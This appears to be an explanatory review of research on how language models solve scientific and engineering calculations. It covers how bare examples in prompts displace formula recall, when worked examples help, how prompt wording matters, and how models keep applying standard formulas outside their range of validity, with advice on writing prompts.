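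GPT-5.2 attempted each task 50 times without examples and 50 times with ten bare examples, for a total of 6,000 trials. Every trial used new numbers, and both prompts included an instruction to show the reasoning. GPT-4o then classified the solutions as formula-based, fitted or mixed. In a mixed solution, the model names a law but takes some of its coefficients from the examples. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 96 of 100 solutions.

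| Field | Correct, no examples | Correct, ten examples | Change (points) | Formula-based, no examples | Formula-based, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% | −15.7 | 100% | 80.3% |
| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% | −6.2 | 91.8% | 81.3% |
| Physics | 85.0% | 85.2% | +0.2 | 99.8% | 93.8% |
| Biology | 71.2% | 72.5% | +1.3 | 87.8% | 74.7% |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% | +13.3 | 85.7% | 65.7% |

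With examples in the prompt, the share of formula-based solutions fell in every field, by 6 to 20 percentage points. Accuracy fell sharply in economics but rose almost as much in geoscience, so the average over all 60 tasks hardly changed, from 73.2% to 71.8%, and a developer who looked only at that average would miss the effect. A single example cut accuracy in economics to 76.4%, and twenty examples had about the same effect as ten.

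Most solutions still used a formula, though. In economics, only 2% of the solutions with examples were pure fits, and another 18% were mixed. Part of the shift may come from the prompt's layout, with "Training examples" followed by a "Test example". These are terms from machine learning, where the usual task is to fit a pattern.

The effect of examples varied widely between tasks within each field. Examples cut accuracy from 76% to 14% on a task about the income a consumer needs, and from 100% to 44% on one that uses the Nernst equation, which relates a battery's voltage to the concentrations inside it. On the sediment task, they raised accuracy from 26% to 100%. Without that task and one on the slip of a geological fault, the average gain in geoscience shrinks from 13.3 percentage points to 4.6. The fall in chemistry could be due to chance once the analysis allows for variation between tasks.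 GPT-5.2 solved the cooling task 26% of the time without examples and 18% with them. This version of the task is harder than one with equally spaced readings because finding the hidden parameters requires a numerical search.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 showed the same contrast between fields. Examples lowered their accuracy in economics by 6.9, 10.3 and 6.4 points, and raised it in geoscience by 15.3, 18.3 and 10.0 points. Averaged over the five fields, each model's accuracy was 0.5 to 2.5 points higher with examples, so the results don't show that bare examples make answers worse overall.

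Written solutions may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so Jang and colleagues also measured answer probabilities in three small open models. For each of 300 problems, they compared the probability of the right answer with that of the answer predicted by a linear regression on the ten examples. Adding the examples typically made the regression's answer about 4 times as probable in Qwen2.5-7B and about 16 times as probable in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The right answer became 2.4 to 5.5 times less probable. This is good evidence that the examples shift these models towards fitting, and it doesn't depend on GPT-4o's sorting, but the models are far weaker than GPT-5.2.

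The researchers also compared the models' internal activity in different fields. In each model, adding examples to the prompt made the activity more similar for at least eight of the ten pairs of fields. The researchers take this as a sign that the models were doing the same kind of fitting in every field, but prompts that consist mostly of number lists would probably produce similar activity whatever method the models used.

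### Interpolating the surplus in a market

One of the economics tasks uses Cournot's model, in which two firms each choose how much to produce, given the other's output. The price is P = a − bQ, where Q is their total output, and each unit costs c to make. The solver has to infer a, b and c from market data.

The first firm's profit is (a − bq₁ − bq₂ − c)·q₁, which is largest when

a − c − 2bq₁ − bq₂ = 0

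The firms are identical, so q₁ = q₂ = (a − c)/(3b), and the total output is Q = 2(a − c)/(3b). The task asks for the consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they actually paid. On a graph this is a triangle of width Q and height a − P, which equals bQ:

surplus = ½·b·Q² = 2(a − c)²/(9b)

Without examples, GPT-5.2 derived this formula and got the right answer, 1,481.5. With examples, it still derived the total output correctly, as 66.7, but then looked for the examples with the nearest outputs. These had outputs of 60 and 70 and surpluses of 1,216.5 and 1,706.5, and the model drew a straight line between them:

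1,216.5 + 0.67 × 490.0 = 1,544.8

This is 4% too high, mainly because the surplus depends on the slope b as well as on Q, and the three markets had different slopes. Working backwards from the formula gives slopes of about 0.676 and 0.696 for the two examples and 0.667 for the new market. If all three slopes had been 0.667, the same interpolation would have given about 1,489, which is within 1% of the right answer, so replacing a curve with a straight line accounts for little of the error.

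Accuracy on this task fell from 100% to 74%. The model could recall the formula and had done the harder half of the derivation, but it used the examples for a step that needed only one more line of algebra.

### What the examples supplied in the sediment task

A grain that sinks at a constant speed takes 132.2 units of time to fall through a depth of about 10.65. The sediment task asks how long it takes after a "depth shift" of about 5.28. Without examples, as mentioned earlier, GPT-5.2 subtracted the shift and got 66.61. With ten examples, it inferred that the time scales with the "effective fall distance" and wrote

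new time = old time × (depth + shift)/depth

which gives the expected 197.73.

This second solution follows from motion at constant speed, though Jang and colleagues class it as pattern-fitting without physics. A grain falling at constant speed has a speed of depth/old time, so it needs (depth + shift) × old time/depth to cover the new distance, which is the same expression. The model applied a correct law both times, and it learned from the examples that a positive shift makes the water deeper.

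Jang and colleagues agree that the examples supplied the convention, and they found the same pattern across geoscience. Examples reduced the share of solutions that used the right law but the wrong numbers from 44% to 20%. They still count this improvement as a loss of knowledge, because the model inferred the relation from the examples instead of deriving it. But when a user's question left out the convention, the examples gave the model information it needed.

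Missing conventions probably don't explain everything. Without examples, GPT-5.2 was right at least 98% of the time on tasks about a change in a glacier's thickness or the distance to an earthquake. A direct test would state the convention in words and give no examples, but Jang and colleagues did not report such a test.

In economics, GPT-5.2 gave 94 fewer right answers out of 600 when the prompt included examples. The change of route that Jang and colleagues describe accounts directly for only about half of this drop, since about 45 of the losses came from solutions that moved to fitted or mixed routes. The other 49 or so were among solutions that GPT-4o still classed as formula-based, whose accuracy fell from 88.3% to 78.2%. Either the examples also led to mistakes within derivations, or GPT-4o missed some of the fitting.

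Interpolation works best when the answer depends on the hidden parameters in a simple way. On the five tasks where the last step is linear, examples raised accuracy from 58.8% to 75.2%, while on the other 55 they lowered it from 74.5% to 71.5%. Jang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.2 could learn a hidden relation from examples alone. If the answer was one of the listed inputs, five examples were enough for a perfect score. If it depended on hidden parameters, accuracy was about 15% even with twenty examples. A model can use ten bare examples to work out whether a formula takes a plus or minus sign, but it seldom learns an unfamiliar law from them.

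### Taking away the field's vocabulary

Jang and colleagues suggest that examples displace formulas so easily because models recall formulas by recognising words. To test this, they replaced each field's vocabulary with made-up terms and kept the mathematics the same. Accuracy without examples fell from 55–88% to 2.5–14%. Adding ten bare examples raised it to 22–40%. They conclude that recall depends on recognising keywords, not on reasoning about the problem's structure.

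The vocabulary also carries information, however. Suppose the cooling problem no longer mentions cooling or temperature, and says only that a quantity reads 80, 50 and 35 at times 0, 10 and 20. Newton's law fits these readings, but so does

y = −10 + 90/(1 + 0.05t)

which passes through all three points exactly. It reaches 30 at 25 minutes, compared with 25.8 for Newton's law. The two formulas differ far more for other targets. By the second one, the quantity reaches 20 after 40 minutes, whereas by Newton's law it never quite does. No solver, human or machine, can tell from the three readings which formula is right. The word "cooling" is what rules out the second one.

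The collapse in accuracy could therefore mean that the model failed to recognise a solvable problem, or that the problem was no longer solvable. The partial recovery with examples fits both explanations, since examples restore some of the missing information. A prompt that used made-up terms but stated the governing equation would distinguish between them.

Milder changes in vocabulary reduce accuracy much less. Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025), in *From Canonical to Complex*, replaced technical terms with near-synonyms in 33 multiple-choice questions on thermodynamics. GPT-4o scored 52% on the originals, 53% after moderate changes and 49% after severe ones. One severe version changed "process of an ideal gas" to "gas step" but kept symbols such as ΔU for the change in energy, so the model could still identify the topic.

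### Four attempts to protect recall

Jang and colleagues tried four ways to get the model to use the formula while keeping the ten examples in the prompt. They named the law, told the model not to fit a pattern, asked it to check its answer by rederiving it from first principles, or had it state the formula before it saw any examples. Each figure below is the percentage of correct answers over 20 trials per task, and the averages weight the five fields equally.

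| Prompt | Economics | Chemistry | Physics | Biology | Geoscience | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 88.3 | 66.0 | 85.0 | 71.2 | 55.3 | 73.2 |
| Ten bare examples | 72.7 | 59.8 | 85.2 | 72.5 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| Examples, law named | 67.9 | 51.7 | 77.5 | 48.3 | 77.9 | 64.7 |
| Examples, fitting forbidden | 69.2 | 49.6 | 80.8 | 48.8 | 76.3 | 64.9 |
| Examples, then self-verification | 62.9 | 52.9 | 72.5 | 46.3 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
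| Formula stated first, then examples | 75.4 | 63.3 | 85.0 | 68.8 | 70.0 | 72.5 |

(The first two rows come from the main experiment, with 50 trials per task.)

Stating the formula first worked best, but it recovered only 2.7 of the 15.7 points that economics had lost. Naming the law and forbidding fitting gave the best results in geoscience but lowered scores in every other field below those with the examples alone. The 24-point drop in biology is hard to explain, since the prompt named the right law. The prompt gave only the name, as in "This problem follows the Cobb-Douglas production function", so the model still had to recall the equation and choose its conventions.

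Self-verification had the lowest average. The model already had an answer when it began to check, so the score must have fallen because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. In economics and chemistry, leaving out the examples worked better than any of the four remedies and needs no extra instructions.

### Thinking mode was off

Jang and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of 0.0, which makes a model choose the most probable next word each time. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* explains that the model accepts a temperature only when its reasoning effort is "none", the default, and otherwise returns an error. GPT-5.2 must therefore have had thinking mode off. It wrote out its steps in the answer but did no separate reasoning first.

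This limits how far the results apply to current models, many of which use extended reasoning by default. Reasoning at length might reveal that an interpolated surplus disagrees with the formula. Jang and colleagues leave open whether much more reasoning would remove the effect.

In tests of other reasoning models, thinking didn't always protect against misleading examples. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models worked examples that closely matched each question, with long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a strong model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one example lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points and three lowered it by 4 to 8. On the AIME, a mathematics competition, three examples lowered accuracy by up to 35 points.

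Wang and colleagues found that the models often treated a similar question as identical to the example and copied steps from it. At other times they missed the useful part of the method. In one AIME problem, people sit in a row of 16 chairs so that nobody has a neighbour on both sides, which means no three adjacent chairs can all be occupied. The example showed how to turn a rule about neighbours into a list of forbidden patterns. The model assumed that no two people could sit side by side instead of listing the patterns for the new problem.

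### When worked examples help

Worked examples can still be very effective. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 worked examples of the same task, including the formula and full derivation, it scored between 98.6% and 99.7% in every field. That means at most two errors in the 360 physics trials, so it must have solved the cooling task at least 28 times out of 30. It also solved at least 29 of 30 trials of a task on relative prices that it had always failed when given bare examples or none. The model could do these calculations once the prompt showed which procedure to use.

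Jang and colleagues point out that this measures copying, not recall. When the ten worked examples came from other tasks in the same field, accuracy in economics was 77.5%, compared with 88.3% without any examples, and accuracy in geoscience was 66.9%. Seeing careful derivations in general did not make the model's own derivations more reliable. The examples helped greatly only when they showed the procedure the question needed.

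Research problems fall in between, because the procedure is similar but not identical. In *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics*, Hell and Thiele (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine problems in modified gravity, the study of alternatives to Einstein's theory. For each problem, Claude had to find the independent ways in which space-time and other fields can ripple. It ran its calculations in Maple, a computer algebra program, and Hell and Thiele varied what the prompt contained besides the problem.

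| Material in the prompt | Problems solved out of 9 |
|---|---|
| A written recipe for the method, with no code | 3 |
| Ten worked examples | 5 |
| Three worked examples chosen for breadth | 5 |
| Three worked examples tailored to earlier mistakes | 7 |

With only the recipe, Claude used Maple very little and restarted its session nine times per problem on average, compared with about twice when it had examples. Hell and Thiele conclude that worked examples are essential. The evidence is thin because they ran each problem only once and wrote the tailored examples after seeing which of these nine problems had gone wrong. Part of the benefit may also have come from the working Maple code in the examples rather than from the physics.

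With three broad examples, Claude misread "flat background" as an expanding universe with flat space, when the problems meant empty, unchanging space-time. For the tailored set, Hell and Thiele added a sentence explaining the phrase. As in the sediment task, part of what the model needed was a convention, which one sentence can supply.

Claude also repeated an omission in the examples. None of the three tailored examples included ripples in an extra field, and Claude left them out in both of the problems it still failed. On a well-known problem, Claude used a familiar trick from the literature when it had the general examples, but switched to another method after a tailored example showed it. The example replaced recall in this case, though both methods gave the right result. Hell and Thiele retried four of the failed attempts with a short thinking allowance, and all four failed again.

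Tests on textbook problems give mixed results. Dan, Cai and Wang (2025), in *Symbolic or Numerical?*, found that three worked examples raised DeepSeek-R1's average on physics questions from 75.9% to 81.3%. Its score on classical dynamics rose from 62.5% to 84.8%, but its score on thermodynamics fell from 76.5% to 66.1%. The same examples cut the average of DeepSeek-V3, which has no thinking mode, from 59.5% to 37.1%. Some of these percentages don't correspond to a whole number of questions in the question sets the paper describes, so the comparison is rough. On easier material, *TEMPER* (2026) reports that twelve open models averaged 80.9% on school mathematics problems without worked examples and 74.9% with eight.

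Models can also combine examples with what they already know. In *Learning vs Retrieval* (2024), models estimated quantities from lists of examples. With more examples, they relied more on the examples and less on their existing knowledge, which fits Jang and colleagues' finding. But they did better when the variables in the same examples had meaningful names rather than anonymous ones, because the names let them use their knowledge as well.

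### Lupsasca's warm-up problem

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 Pro found Lupsasca's black-hole symmetries on its second attempt, after it was given an easier problem. OpenAI nevertheless describes the model as having found them "with minimal guidance".

The equation describes waves that don't change with time around a rotating black hole. A symmetry of the equation is a transformation that turns every solution into another solution. When Lupsasca first asked for the symmetries, the model reasoned for about five minutes and wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. He then opened a new session and asked the same question about flat space, where the black hole's mass and rotation are zero. The model found all the symmetries in about ten minutes. In the same session, he repeated the original question word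 for word, and the model gave the right answer after 18 minutes.

The warm-up resembles a worked example, except that the model wrote the solution itself. It was also closer to the target than it looks. In flat space, the equation uses a distance ρ from the axis and a height z. For a black hole of mass M and rotation a, the equation uses a radius r and the cosine x of an angle. Substitute

ρ² = (r² − 2Mr + a²)(1 − x²)

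z = (r − M)x

and the black-hole equation becomes exactly the flat one. For example, moving every solution along z is an obvious symmetry in flat space, and rewriting that shift in terms of r and x gives the first of the black-hole symmetries. So a model that had the flat answer in front of it needed only the right change of variables. Bubeck and colleagues suggest this as one possible route, along with guessing a curved version of the flat symmetries.

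One successful run can't show how much the warm-up contributed. The second attempt also had a fresh session and more than three times as much reasoning, and the account does not report a second try without the warm-up, which might also have succeeded. Even so, the method carries little risk when the simpler problem has a known answer, because the user can check the model's answer before going on.

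When the gluon researchers moved on to gravitons, they similarly gave GPT-5.2 Pro their finished gluon paper and asked it to construct the corresponding result for gravity, according to OpenAI's *Extending single minus amplitudes to gravitons*. The model did so using the directed matrix-tree theorem, a theorem about networks, which OpenAI calls a surprising choice. The solved example evidently did not limit the model to copying.

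### The wording of the question

Leaving a small detail out of a prompt can matter more than the prompt's style. In *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them*, Borse, Bralin and colleagues (2026) asked o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, about a small sphere that rolls down the inside of a spinning bowl. When the question placed the sphere "at its rim", the model calculated the sphere's height over time correctly. Without those words, the question didn't give the starting height, and the model's numerical results were typically wrong or misleading over five attempts. When a diagram replaced most of the description, the model described the motion without calculating it numerically.

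Geißler and colleagues tested 17 ways of asking GPT-4o their thermodynamics questions, including requests to reason step by step, appeals to expertise and emotional pleas. Scores ranged from 36% to 54%, but the best elaborate prompts did about as well as a plain request for the answer. Asking the model to eliminate wrong options did worse. Muddled wording in the question lowered the score from 52% to 40%, while moderate spelling mistakes had no effect. The choice of model had a far larger effect, with scores from 20% to 88% on the same questions.

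Irrelevant numbers can distract models too. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a question about the force on an object moving in a circle. The right answer is 18 newtons, but the prompt also gave an irrelevant wall temperature. When that temperature was 18 °C, a Qwen model assigned the right answer about a tenth of its former probability, though it gave the same wrong answer, 6 newtons, at every temperature. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant quantities to worked examples, such as the weight of some marbles in a problem about how many there were. The examples were still correct, but they could lower accuracy, especially for small models and hard problems.

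### What to put in a prompt

A good prompt for a derived quantity gives the physical situation, the inputs with their units, the governing law if the user knows it, and the conventions. For the cooling problem, it might read:

"An object cools in a steady draught. Its temperature is 80 °C at the start, 50 °C after 10 minutes and 35 °C after 20 minutes. Use Newton's law of cooling, T = T_env + A·exp(−kt), with constant k. Find T_env, A and k first, then the time from the start until the object reaches 30 °C."

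The words "from the first reading" rule out an answer of 5.8 minutes, which would be correct if time were measured from the last reading. Asking the model for the hidden parameters gives the reader something to check. Writing out the equation is safer than naming it, as long as the equation applies to the situation described.

When a known law governs the problem, it is best to leave bare examples out of the prompt. A sentence such as "a positive shift makes the water deeper" can show a convention without giving the model numbers to interpolate between. Solved cases are more useful as questions to test the model with afterwards. The prompt should also leave out the answer the user expects and any measurement that doesn't affect the result.

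A worked example is worth including when the task follows a procedure that is hard to describe, such as a laboratory's own method. The example should be of the same task, show the full derivation, and include every step the new problem needs, because a model may leave out any step the example omits. If the new problem differs from the example, the user should say how.

When only a loosely related example is available, Wang and colleagues first have the model compare it with the new problem and write down which parts of the method carry over. The model then solves the new problem from those notes, without the example in the prompt. GPT-4.1's score on the AIME rose from 34% with no example to 48% with this procedure, a gain of only about four problems, since the two 2025 AIME contests have 30 in total. A user can do the same manually by copying the notes into a new conversation.

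When no law is known, as with the strength of a new alloy, the examples are the only evidence, and it is right to fit them. A regression program will fit them more predictably than a language model and can also estimate how uncertain the fit is.

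## Does the model notice when a familiar formula stops applying?

Writing the governing law into a prompt helps only if the law holds in the situation described. If the user leaves the law out, the model has to choose one, and the standard formula is the easiest to recall. Small open models often use that formula where it doesn't apply, and so do some much larger models with thinking mode off. With thinking mode on, two large models correctly solved nearly all the problems in one set of this kind.

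The most detailed evidence comes from Ran and colleagues, whose snowmelt and carbon dioxide cases appeared earlier. Each of their 72 cases, which they call mechanisms, has a standard formula, a condition where that formula fails, and a replacement. Two of the researchers independently checked all three parts against textbooks and papers.

### Four versions of each problem

The researchers wrote each problem in four versions that differ by one sentence. The table gives an example for carbon dioxide, with illustrative numbers.

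| Version | What the problem states |
|---|---|
| Formula valid | The concentration rises from 280 to 290 parts per million |
| Formula invalid | The concentration rises from 280 to 560 parts per million |
| Correct formula given | The same rise to 560, plus the formula that applies |
| Warning only | The same rise to 560, plus a statement that the standard formula does not hold |

The standard formula had to agree with the right answer to within 2% in the valid version and miss it by at least 15% in the invalid one. Every version included all the quantities the right formula needs, and each mechanism had 20 sets of numbers. The models answered by writing a short program, which the researchers ran, and an answer within 5% counted as correct.

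### Doubling carbon dioxide

Climate scientists measure the warming effect of extra carbon dioxide as radiative forcing, the change it makes to the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre. A good approximation is

F = 5.35·ln(C/C₀)

where C₀ is the starting concentration and C the new one. For a small rise the curve is almost straight, with a slope of 5.35/C₀, so a simpler rule works:

F ≈ 5.35·(C − C₀)/C₀

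For a rise from 280 to 290 parts per million, the linear rule gives 0.191 and the logarithm 0.188, a difference of 2%. For a doubling to 560, the results are

linear: 5.35 × 280/280 = 5.35

logarithmic: 5.35 × ln 2 = 3.71

At 560 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the linear rule gives an answer that is 44% too high. The air is already nearly opaque at the wavelengths that carbon dioxide absorbs best, so adding more of the gas increases absorption mainly at the edges of that band. Each extra part per million at 560 has half the effect it had at 280. The wrong answer has the right units and a believable size, so only someone who knows the right value or the limits of the rule would question it.

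### A slow particle and a fast wind

Stokes's law gives the speed at which a small particle settles through air, treating the air as a continuous fluid that clings to the particle's surface. That assumption fails when the particle is about as small as the distance an air molecule travels between collisions. Air then slips past the surface, drag falls and the particle sinks faster. The Cunningham slip correction accounts for this effect. In Ran and colleagues' example, Stokes's law gives 4.16 micrometres per second and the corrected speed is 7.16. At the corrected speed, the particle would take 39 hours to fall one metre in still air, compared with 67 hours under Stokes's law.

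Remembering the correction may not be enough. If the problem gives the speed and asks for the particle's diameter, the correction depends on the unknown diameter, so the solver must guess a diameter, compute the correction and repeat until the diameter and correction are consistent. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that models answering in prose often stopped after one substitution, or wrote that they needed to iterate without doing so. Models that wrote and ran code could complete the iterations.

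The second example concerns weather radar, which works out the wind's speed along the beam from how much the returning wave shifts between one pulse and the next. A shift of more than half a wavelength looks the same as a smaller shift in the opposite direction. Above a limit called the Nyquist velocity, the radar therefore displays the wrong speed. In the example, the true speed is 21.0 metres per second and the limit works out at 14.44, so the display shows

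21.0 − 2 × 14.44 = −7.88

The standard assumption is that the displayed speed equals the true one. Here it gets both the speed and the direction wrong.

### How often models missed the limit

Ran and colleagues tested nine open models with up to 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They ran seven of them with thinking mode both off and on, for a total of 16 configurations. Every configuration scored lower when the standard formula was invalid, by 13 to 57 percentage points. These figures exclude three mechanisms that the researchers later reworded, and including them makes every drop larger.

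Four larger models, all with thinking mode off, had losses of a similar size. GPT-5.5 lost 12 points, GPT-5.4 lost 20, DeepSeek V4 Flash lost about 27 and MiniMax-M3 lost 32.

Many wrong answers came from applying the wrong formula correctly. In each of the 16 configurations, between 32% and 69% of the wrong answers to invalid versions were within 2% of the value the standard formula gives. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the share was 46%.

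Harder calculation probably does not explain the lower accuracy on the invalid versions. When the prompt gave the correct formula, accuracy ranged from 8 points below its level on the valid version to 14 points above it, so the models could do the arithmetic. When the prompt only warned that the standard formula did not hold, accuracy rose by just 0.7 to 8.4 points.

A separate test on 54 altered textbook problems checked whether any change to a familiar problem would have the same effect. Changes that made the usual method invalid lowered accuracy by 12.7 points more than changes that left it valid.

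Failure depended more on the formula than on the field. Mechanism accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy on invalid versions, while the researchers detected no effect of subfield. For seven mechanisms, every open configuration that could solve the valid version failed the invalid one. These included the exponential growth of water vapour pressure with temperature and the path of sunlight through the air when the sun is near the horizon. With the sun 3 degrees above the horizon, the usual flat-Earth formula makes an instrument underestimate the haze by 21%.

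To see how large such errors can be, the researchers applied the original method to 280 altered textbook problems. The typical error was 55%, and in 19 problems the answer was off by more than a factor of ten. These errors come from using the original method, not from the models' own answers, and the researchers had chosen changes that would make a difference to the answer.

### Judging the formula and then using it anyway

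A model can correctly state that a formula fails and still calculate with it. When Ran and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash each problem, they also asked whether the standard formula held. It answered "no" for 32% of the versions where the formula failed and 6% of those where it held. If half of a user's problems lie outside the formula's range, a "no" from this model would be right about 84% of the time. A "yes" would be weak evidence that the formula holds, because 42% of the problems that received one would be outside the range.

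DeepSeek's judgement of whether the formula was valid had little effect on its calculation. Among its wrong answers to invalid versions, 52% matched the standard formula's value when it had called the formula valid, and 53% did when it had called the formula invalid.

The researchers also tried asking the model for its judgement first and then reminding it of that judgement. Overall accuracy changed by less than one point. Even on the problems that DeepSeek had judged invalid, the reminder added only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

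A likely reason is that a model can detect that a formula is wrong without having a better one. The task required a program that returns a number, and a model with no replacement could still meet that requirement by using the standard formula. This would also explain why a warning alone helped so little.

The results don't show whether the model lacked the replacement formula or failed to recall it. The carbon dioxide problem suggests a failure to recall in at least one case. The small model Qwen3.5-9B never used the right formula successfully in 1,280 attempts at the invalid version. It then learned to solve the problem through training that rewarded correct answers but never showed it the formula, so it probably already knew the formula. Asking this model to recall the relevant formulas before solving also raised its accuracy on invalid versions by 11 points, but the same request made almost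 no difference to the older Qwen3-8B.

### One formula or a handbook

Supplying the right formula worked far better than any of these prompts. On 17 mechanisms, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 23% of the invalid versions correctly from memory. It got 54% with a handbook of 60 formulas in the prompt, including the right one for every problem, and 97% with only the right formula. As in open-book medical calculation, the model could apply a formula it was given but had trouble choosing one.

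A user who knows which formula applies should therefore paste in that formula without the rest of the chapter. Users who don't know that the standard formula fails can't do this, and they are the most at risk. They could instead look up the standard formula's range of validity and check whether their inputs fall within it, which takes less expertise than finding the replacement.

### Correct answers that fail with new numbers

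Before training their small models, Ran and colleagues collected 64 attempts from them at each invalid problem. On some mechanisms, only a few attempts were correct. Each attempt was a program, so the researchers could rerun it with new numbers that were also outside the standard formula's range. Only about half of these correct programs gave the right answer for the new numbers.

Carbon dioxide shows how this can happen. Suppose a program multiplies the rise in concentration by the slope halfway between the start and the end. For a rise from 280 to 560 parts per million, the halfway point is 420 and the program gives

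5.35 × 280/420 = 3.57

This is within 4% of 3.71, so it would pass. For a rise to 1,120, the same method gives 6.42 instead of 7.42 and fails. A user with the model's code can run the same check on any answer for which a second correct value is available.

### Thinking mode changes the result

Ran and colleagues also tested models on 46 textbook problems, separate from the 72 mechanisms. They had changed one condition in each problem so that the original method no longer worked. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash attempted each problem three times with thinking mode on. GPT-5.5 failed 2 of its 138 attempts, and DeepSeek V4 Flash failed 4 of its 138.

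| Model | Correct, thinking off | Correct, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.3% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.5% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71.1% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.4% | 73.9% |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 17.5% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 28.9% |

(The figures for Gemma, Granite and Qwen3-8B cover 38 of the 46 problems.)

Even with thinking mode off, GPT-5.5 solved 79.0% of the original problems and about the same share of the changed ones. Its errors on this set were therefore mostly ordinary mistakes rather than failures to notice the change. In August, the same research group had concluded that even frontier models often return to a familiar method when a condition rules it out. Based on the November figures, that conclusion seems too pessimistic for the best models in thinking mode.

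These results don't prove that the weakness has gone. The researchers did not run GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek with thinking on for the 72 mechanisms, which involve less common formulas. With thinking on, Gemma 4 31B solved 93.9% of the changed textbook problems but still lost 13 points on the mechanisms when the standard formula became invalid. For some smaller models, thinking mode widened the gap between valid and invalid versions, with Qwen3-8B's loss growing from 31 to 53 points.

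The evidence of frequent misuse therefore covers two groups of models. The first is open models of up to about 30 billion parameters, with thinking mode on or off, which a laboratory or hospital might run on its own computers. The second is GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax-M3 with thinking mode off. Developers can easily use this setting without noticing, since it was the default when they called GPT-5.2. Ran and colleagues tested no Claude model and no version of GPT-6.

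### Training small models to use the right formula

Ran and colleagues then tried to correct the weakness by training small models, mainly Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. This raised Qwen3.5-9B from 34.8% to 54.9% on the 46 changed textbook problems, about level with DeepSeek V4 Flash with thinking off. But it could only strengthen solutions that the model already found sometimes. Of 14 mechanisms that Qwen3-8B had never solved in 1,280 attempts each, 13 stayed unsolved under every version of this training that started from the untrained model. Showing the model one to four correct programs as worked examples first raised its final accuracy on a group of mechanisms like these by 61 points, while a one-sentence statement of the formula had no clear effect. In another method,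 a copy of the model that could see the correct formula guided the training word by word, which raised accuracy on seven unsolved mechanisms from 0% to 71%. However, both Qwen models became slightly worse at saying whether the standard formula applied on the mechanisms they had learned through reinforcement learning alone.

### High-speed flight, nozzles and quantum fields

Other research groups have found the same kind of error. In *TPS-CalcBench*, Zheng, Qiao and Huang (2026) tested models on 420 problems about vehicles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Choosing the wrong formula was the most common error, at about 18% of those recorded. That percentage is rough because another language model did the marking and a length limit cut many of its reports short. Giving GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a calculator did not improve their choice of formula. A one-page sheet of 20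 formulas improved it slightly, by 0.05 and 0.12 points on a scale from 0 to 2.

In one question, GPT-5.2 had to prove that the pressure coefficient, a scaled measure of the pressure on a surface, stops depending on speed when a vehicle flies fast enough. It started from linearised theory, which works up to about three times the speed of sound. For a thin wedge, that theory makes the coefficient proportional to 1/√(M² − 1), where M is the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. The model still concluded that the coefficient stops depending on speed, even though this formula makes it halve between M = 10 and M = 20.

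*Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) reports that models that read diagrams frequently use empirical heat-transfer formulas outside their valid range. In a related error, a model applied Bernoulli's equation, which links a fluid's speed to its pressure, to water leaving a nozzle. It calculated an exit pressure 364 kilopascals above the surrounding air pressure, but the nozzle opened into the air, so the two pressures had to be equal.

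The best current models do better than those tested in 2025. *CMT-Benchmark* (2025), which contains 50 problems written by specialists in the physics of solids and liquids, describes models that recognised a textbook example from its vocabulary and then made mistakes when the problem differed slightly from it. By October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol in thinking mode had answered all 75 of the quantum field theory problems set by Liu and colleagues, but few of those problems were designed to test where a formula stops applying.

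### Beams that lift off or collapse

In structural engineering, a common formula for a beam resting on soil treats the soil as a row of springs fixed to the beam. Real soil can push up on the beam but cannot pull it down. The formula therefore stops applying when a heavy load near one end makes the other end lift, because the springs would hold that end down. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) describes a 7.8-metre beam whose left-hand 2.15 metres rise off the ground.

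The researchers gave 14 models 25 problems of this general kind, each crossing a boundary between two types of behaviour. Seven models solved at least 22, and GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 in each of three runs. The middle group, from Claude Opus 4.8 with 19 to Claude Sonnet 5 with 13, mostly failed by using recognisable textbook shortcuts. The comparison is a little unfair to Sonnet 5, because the researchers chose the problem types partly from what it had got wrong.

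A shortcut can also be accurate for one quantity and wrong for another. In a problem about a curved strip that snaps from one shape to another, a simple approximation gives the snapping force to within 0.3%, but its value for the bending moment at the clamp is off by 68%. Checking only the force would not reveal this error.

Beyond some limits, no other formula replaces the familiar one, because the state in question can't exist. As the load on a steel beam grows, the beam yields at one point after another until it collapses. It can't carry more than this collapse load, so a question about the stresses left after removing a larger load has no answer. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, set loads at known distances above and below collapse and asked models for several quantities at once. Each reply had to end with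 the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

Claude Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected at most 2 of 20 beams with loads 10 to 30% beyond collapse. One of these beams could carry 1.701 times its reference load, and the problem specified 2.211 times. Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the collapse load, but still gave a value for the leftover moment and marked the problem as solved. When asked separately for the collapse loads, the models were typically accurate to within 0.014%, so imprecise calculation can't explain why they accepted the overloaded beams.

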